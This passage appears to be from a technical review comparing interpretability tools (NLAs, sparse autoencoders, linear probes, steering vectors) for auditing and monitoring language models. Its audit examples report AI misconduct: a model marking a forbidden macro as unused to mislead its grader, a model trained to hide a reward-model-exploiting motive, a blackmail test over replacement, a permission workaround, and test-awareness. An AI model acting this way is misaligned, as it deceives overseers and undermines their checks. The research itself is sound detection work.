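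The usual alternative is a difference-of-means vector, the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't. It needs new examples for every concept, while HyperSteer needs only a sentence. To compare them, a language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for following the instruction, for answering the original request and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so points of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. The table shows the averages for instructions that HyperSteer had trained on and for new ones:

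| Method | Gemma 2 2B, familiar | Gemma 2 2B, new | Gemma 2 9B, familiar | Gemma 2 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

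HyperSteer did far better than difference of means, even on new instructions. It improved further when it also received the model's activations on the original request, which suggests that the best vector for a concept depends on the context. Sun and colleagues note that the quality of the Gemma Scope labels limits the quality of their training concepts.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of 23 methods on the same two models, confirms HyperSteer's advantage over difference of means but also measures the side effects. On the smaller model, HyperSteer raised the score for expressing the concept by 0.79 points out of 2, compared with 0.31 for difference of means. It lowered fluency less (0.16 against 0.26) but relevance more (0.34 against 0.27). Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11 and fluency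 by 0.01. When the requests were in other languages, HyperSteer's effect on the concept stayed the same, but its loss of fluency almost tripled. Yang and colleagues conclude that no method of steering activations beats prompting without greater side effects overall.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) extended the NLA edits from single tokens to whole chains of reasoning. Models that reason in writing often check their work in paragraphs that begin "Wait" or "But", and many of these checks don't change the answer. Vitenko trained a small NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and chose one solution to a competition problem that had 35 places where the model was about to start such a paragraph. At each place, the last paragraph of the verbalizer's description predicted the coming text. Vitenko replaced this prediction with a fixed passage about continuing the derivation, and took the difference between the two reconstructions,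 as in the rabbit edit.

VERS scales each of the 35 differences to length 1, averages them, and scales the average to length 1. This gives a direction N, which VERS adds to the activation at paragraph breaks while the model works on other problems. As before, a constant α sets the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length.

For comparison, Vitenko also built a difference-of-means vector from 297 solutions, using activations before ordinary paragraphs and before paragraphs that begin with "Wait". As a third method, Vitenko told the model to be concise.

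| Test | Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 997 easy school problems | VERS | 42.9% | −0.78 |
| | Difference of means | 26.8% | −0.30 |
| | Asking for concision | 37.0% | −0.55 |
| 500 harder problems (MATH-500) | VERS | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| | Difference of means | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| | Asking for concision | 23.9% | −1.75 |

VERS saved the most text but also lost the most accuracy. Vitenko tuned the strength of each vector separately, choosing α = 1 for VERS and 0.5 for difference of means. In a smaller test with equal strengths, both removed about 90% of the doubting paragraphs, but VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55% and difference of means by 27%. Random vectors of the same size did not shorten the reasoning. On competition problems, VERS lost 3 to 7 points of accuracy at every model size, perhaps because more of the checks are necessary on such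 problems.

An edit's wording only partly predicts its effect. Single edits usually worked as intended. Before paragraphs that began with "Wait", the edit about continuing lowered the rate of doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector. But an averaged direction that Vitenko built from a passage that predicts doubt did not make the model doubt more often, while adding −N did. Rewording the passage about continuing also changed the direction considerably. Five paraphrases gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.754, an angle of about 41 degrees.

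It is also unclear whether VERS needs descriptions of real activations. Vitenko did not test whether the reconstructor would produce an equally good direction from handwritten sentences alone. The NLA also described this kind of text poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 on reasoning compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats.

### Text first, then a dictionary

Another possible design would use the description as far as it goes and train a dictionary on what it misses:

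h = AR(z) + SAE(h − AR(z)) + error

Here h is the activation, z is its description and AR(z) is the reconstruction from the description. The SAE receives only the remainder, h − AR(z). This design is hypothetical, as nobody seems to have published a test of it.

Suppose the text explains 75% of the variance, which leaves 25%. If the dictionary explains 40% of the remainder, it adds 0.40 × 25% = 10%, for a total of 85%. More generally, if the text has an FVE of F and the dictionary explains a share G of the remaining squared error,

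total FVE = F + (1 − F)G

The 40% figure is an assumption. An ordinary dictionary can reach an FVE of about 0.85 without any text, as the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B did in the comparison with random baselines. The combination would therefore need another advantage to be worthwhile, such as using fewer active latents or being easier to read.

The strengths would also measure corrections to the description rather than the full amount of each feature. Suppose "verse" lies along (1, 0) and "rabbit" along (0, 1), and the activation, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). The description mentions both without comparing them, so the reconstructor returns (0.71, 0.71). The remainder is about (0.09, −0.11), so the activation has slightly more verse and slightly less rabbit than the description implies. A strength of zero on a leftover "rabbit" latent would mean that the description implied the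 right amount of rabbit, not that rabbit was absent. The full strength would be the correction plus the amount in AR(z).

These corrections would also vary from one run to the next. A verbalizer samples its words, so it can describe the same activation differently each time, leaving a different remainder and a different list of latents. The dictionary could also hide false claims in the descriptions, because it would correct the error they cause in the reconstruction and keep the total FVE high. Training would also take a lot of compute. At 130 tokens per description, the verbalizer would have to write 1.3 billion tokens for a modest training set of 10 million activations.

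Another untested option, which would take less compute, is to run an existing dictionary on both h and AR(z), at the same length, and compare the strengths. If "rabbit" has a strength of 3 in the original and 1 in the reconstruction, the text has preserved only part of it. The strengths would keep their usual meaning, but their differences would not add up exactly to the remainder, because the encoder sets small values to zero.

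### Numbers in the text

A description could also state strengths directly, as in "a planned rhyme on 'rabbit' (3.0)". No published work seems to have tested this either. The verbalizer could be trained to write the numbers, but training on reconstruction would favor them only if the reconstructor learned to convert a written 3.0 into the right distance along the right direction. This may not work, because NLA descriptions are least reliable on specific details, and in Chalnev's arithmetic test the decoder never gave a correct two-digit answer.

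A simple check would be to change the 3.0 to 5.0 and reconstruct the activation again. If the number means what it appears to mean, the reconstruction should move along the "rabbit" direction by a matching amount and hardly move in other directions. If it doesn't move, the reconstruction doesn't depend on the number.

Copying the numbers from a dictionary would be safer. Software could match phrases in the description to active latents and insert the latents' measured strengths. The numbers would then be real measurements, but a wrong match could attach one to the wrong claim. For example, "planned rhyme" might match a latent that is active on any mention of rabbits. Readers would also need to know the dictionary and the latent's usual range to interpret a value such as 3.0. Ten such numbers, at about three tokens each, would take up nearly a quarter of a 130-token description.

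### A description suggests, a dictionary tests

Researchers can also keep the two representations separate, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for one case in their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs, so they studied a test in which a rigged tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but included an instruction to report results accurately.

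This behaviour has several possible explanations. The model might have worked out the answer before it called the tool, or noticed that 492 looked wrong and recalculated. It might also have planned from the start to mislead the user about the tool. The output alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The NLA descriptions suggested the first explanation, a stored answer. If that is right, a dictionary should show latents related to 491 that are active before the tool returns anything and that influence the final answer. To check this, the researchers used gradients to build their attribution graph. A latent's effect is roughly its strength multiplied by how much the output changes per unit of strength. In an invented example, an "ends in 92" latent has a strength of 5 and raises the score for 492 by 0.2 per unit, while an "ends in 91" latent has a strength of 4 and raises the score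 for 491 by 0.5 per unit. Their effects are 1 and 2, so the weaker latent has the larger effect.

In the real graph, an "ends in 92" latent was active on the tool's output, but the "ends in 91" latents, already active while the model read the problem, had more influence on the final answer. This supports the explanation that the model had already stored its answer, rather than first finding 491 after the tool returned 492.

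Here the description gave a connected account that would have been hard to guess from a long list of latents, and the dictionary gave numerical estimates of the competing influences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest working this way in general, using NLAs as a convenient source of hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them. The estimates come from gradients, so a more direct test would be to switch off the "ends in 91" latents and see whether the model then answers 492.

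This division of labour depends on having the right latents. In the arithmetic case, the dictionary happened to contain latents for the last two digits, which were enough to tell the two answers apart. The claim about deception was harder to test. In the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task forbade macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA descriptions described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. A latent for "grading" could confirm that the model represented a grader, but showing what the variable was for would take a much more specific latent or an experiment on the model's behaviour.

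## Choosing a representation for a given job

It takes a lot of work to get a possible explanation from a description and then test it with a dictionary. For some jobs one of the two is enough, and for others a simpler method does better than both. The most useful evidence therefore comes from comparisons that include a simple baseline, such as reading the transcript or training a linear probe.

### Finding a hidden motive

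Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs and SAEs directly in an auditing game, in which an investigator tries to discover what researchers have trained a model to hide. They used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study of reward models. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while concealing why.

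The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the published version of the game. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports.

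According to Anthropic, agents without the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. A low success rate can still be useful because researchers can repeat an audit. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one win in ten runs would be 72 to 80% with an NLA and at most 26% without one, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

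SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They pointed agents to individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not to the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text without the Oxford documents. In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included those documents. The NLA also had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the modified model.

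Agents did well with a plain text search when they could search only the model's pretraining data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they mostly searched that data, and for them an NLA raised the success rate. For anyone with the training data, searching it is therefore a good first step, including the parts that seem less likely to matter.

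The result with NLAs also depends on the layer. The NLA in the game read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Reward models didn't appear in the descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and would have to train a separate NLA for each one. The 12 to 15% figure is therefore probably optimistic for a single NLA on a new model. Open dictionaries often cover every layer, so someone using them can more easily check other layers.

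### Comparing two versions of a model

If auditors also have the model from before fine-tuning, they can run both versions on the same text and describe the difference between their activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent used each method's output to work out what the fine-tuning had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

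| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questioning the two models | 1.80 |

The activation difference lens did best, even though it combines Patchscopes with two other existing methods and needs no training. The NLA descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the agent often mistook the format for the main change. The baseline was fairly weak because the agent could send the models only five prompts. The comparison didn't include an SAE.

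An NLA trained for the original model often works on a lightly fine-tuned version too, so researchers may not need to train another. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B that conceal a secret word, the FVE was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than for the original. For similar versions of Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.24 to 0.39 lower on prompts related to the secret. The Qwen NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens. It is worth measuring the FVE on the new model before relying on the descriptions.

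Training on differences between models can also help. After this training, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the secret words of models it hadn't trained on in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. The NLA for Gemma-3-12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Detecting a known property

When researchers have labelled examples of what they want to detect, they can train a linear probe directly on the activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared such probes with SAEs for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, phrases intended to get around a model's safeguards.

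On the new prompts, the linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.) The best single latents did worse, and classifiers with five or more latents usually scored slightly lower than the probe. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better, because a classifier that uses only a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

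Training the dictionaries further on conversations improved the results but did not close the gap. The reconstructions had also lost some relevant information. On the new prompts, a probe trained on reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations, although the two probes scored almost equally on familiar prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). As Smith and colleagues summarise it, SAE probes rarely did better than the alternatives, mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples. In a study of biology-related misuse, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs when the classifier used each latent's highest strength in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this approach doesn't consistently beat probes that use attention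 to combine information across tokens.

The dictionaries were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison therefore understates the value of SAEs a little. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar mistakes by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

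### What the negative results mean

SAEs have also done badly at steering. Smith and colleagues cite negative results by Wu and colleagues, who developed the steering benchmark AxBench. SAE latents also did far worse than prompting in the comparison with HyperSteer, so someone who can change the prompt should usually try that first.

After these results, Smith and colleagues gave less priority to improving SAEs, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the probing tests don't show whether a dictionary represents concepts clearly, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. He also argued that a linear probe isn't really an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier. Its success would suggest that this task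 doesn't need interpretability, rather than that SAEs are bad at it.

One of the DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that a clear gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept. Marks's point about what the tests show about dictionaries in general is reasonable, but for someone who only needs a detector, the linear probe is the better choice whichever of them is right.

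Marks sees more promise in cases where researchers can't collect data that isolates what they want to change. One example is the task behind SCR, where researchers must correct a classifier that confuses profession with gender without having examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if developers put enough effort into collecting data.

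### Predicting what a model will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether any of these tools helps to predict a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected answers, mostly in real conversations, and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B said that randomNum(10, 2) in a piece of code returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

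Each experiment tested whether an edit changed the behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to predict the result from the transcript, either alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The NLA and SAE could cover up to 32 tokens at a time, and for each token the SAE gave the labels of the 15 most active latents.

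None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools did influence individual answers. In the example above, an NLA description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped Opus identify the parameter names as the cause. But other outputs misled Opus or left out the relevant information.

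The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how one caused the other. The NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this also explains why such tools do better in auditing games. Fine-tuning for a hidden motive can add ideas that appear nowhere in the prompt to the activations, so they stand out. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, where a reader can already see it.

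The test is a limited guide to harder cases. Most of the behaviours were simple, and some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. Anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly instead of predicting its effect, and a complete CHIVE investigation costs only about $1 to $2. Interpretability tools are most valuable when such experiments are impossible, but their failure on questions with checkable answers gives little reason to trust them there.

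Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs help to generate hypotheses. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, including the answers in Russian and the rigged calculation, and described them to Opus without giving the causes. Opus could guess each one. NLAs can still be useful, since a plausible guess needs evidence, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. But asking a language model for possible explanations takes far less compute than training an NLA, so it makes sense to do that first.

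Another option is to train the model to predict its own behaviour. After training on CHIVE experiments, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did from the transcript. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B did as well when trained on data about each other as when trained on data about themselves, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from special access to their own activations.

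### Searching large collections of text

Researchers can also use a dictionary to study text rather than the model that reads it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary with 65,536 latents. For each document, they recorded each latent's highest activation on any token. This gives a list of labelled properties that researchers can search and count, whether a person or a model wrote the document.

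Researchers used these lists to compare answers from different models to the same prompts. For example, Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other recent models. The baseline, a language model that read the answers and summarised the differences, used roughly two to eight times as many tokens and found differences that were smaller on average. The dictionary saved the most tokens when there were many models to compare, because researchers could reuse each answer's list.

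The dictionary was also useful for finding texts with a certain property rather than texts on a topic. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search by meaning returned a text about loops, while a search using the dictionary returned a text that kept repeating itself. Across six collections, the dictionary generally matched or beat the alternatives, and it did best on text similar to the conversations it was trained on. Combining it with the best alternative worked better than using either alone.

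In another case, the dictionary revealed an unintended pattern in the training data of the language model Tulu 3. Answers to maths prompts often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and Tulu 3 learned to use it, sometimes for coding questions too. A language model that searched the same data for patterns did not find this one.

Dictionaries suit this work partly because it requires little of them. To compare collections, Jiang and colleagues only needed to know whether a latent was active, and they could check the results by reading the texts. Absorption can still cause a search to miss relevant documents. Dictionaries also take more computation than ordinary embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare meanings, so they make the most sense when users need to know which properties a result is based on.

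### Cost and monitoring

Multiplying an activation by a matrix takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Encoding an activation of 4,096 numbers with 65,536 latents therefore takes 2 × 4,096 × 65,536, or about 0.54 billion operations. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4.2 trillion operations to write 300 tokens, nearly 8,000 times as many as the encoding takes.

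| Task for one activation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Apply a linear probe | 8,192 |
| Encode with the dictionary | 0.54 billion |
| Run the 7-billion-parameter model for one token | 14 billion |
| Write a 300-token description | 4.2 trillion |

Encoding every token with the dictionary would add about 4% to the compute needed to run the model, while describing every token in natural language would bring the total to about 300 times that of running the model alone. Researchers who need only one latent from a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary can get it with as little compute as a linear probe. With a TopK dictionary, they have to compute every latent's score to find out which latents stay active.

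For monitoring, it therefore makes sense to run linear probes or a few latents on every token and describe only the tokens they flag. If they flag one token in 10,000, the descriptions add about 0.42 billion operations per token on average, slightly less than encoding every token with the dictionary.

Describing random tokens also limits the compute needed, but it can miss a lot. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, and it sometimes writes that it suspects a test. Descriptions of 50 random tokens per response revealed this suspicion less often than reading the responses did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

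### Use in pre-deployment audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions contained signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

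A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question may lead the model to notice clues it had missed, and the model might not answer honestly. They acknowledge that linear probes could also avoid both problems.

In a post that accompanies the CHIVE paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Anthropic often uses the tools for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. Examples in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include whether the model was thinking about its grader or had negative emotions it didn't express. Anthropic is usually cautious about the answers, but in most of the case studies it doesn't state what a reader could have learned from the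 transcript alone.

Some claims in the cards also imply more than the tools can show. According to one recent card, for example, a model saw its workaround for a permission restriction as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it seen the workaround as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Researchers also often take such readings after the model has acted, when a sign of deception may not reflect any earlier intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment supports them.

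### Where to start

The table lists a starting point for each job, beginning with the simplest method where one is likely to be enough.

| Job | What it needs | Where to start | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a known property | A cheap score for every token | Linear probe, or a latent if there are no labelled examples | Test on data from a different source |
| Steer a model | A reliable change with few side effects | Prompt | Measure fluency and relevance as well as the intended effect |
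| Predict the effect of a prompt edit | Evidence of cause and effect | Run the edited prompt | Compare many answers before and after |
| Explain a puzzling answer | Good hypotheses | Transcript, then an NLA | Change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes |
| Find a hidden motive | Ideas that don't appear in the prompt | Search of the training data, then NLAs at several layers | Repeat the audit and look for independent evidence |
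| Compare two versions of a model | The difference between their activations | Activation difference lens or activation oracle | Question both models about the suspected change |
| Search or compare collections of text | Many labelled properties | Dictionary | Read a sample of the texts |
| Measure or trace a feature | A consistent numerical strength | Dictionary | Retrain the dictionary, and switch the latent off in the model |
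| Study a circle or curve | Distances and angles | Original activations, or groups of latents | Move activations along the curve and watch the model's predictions |
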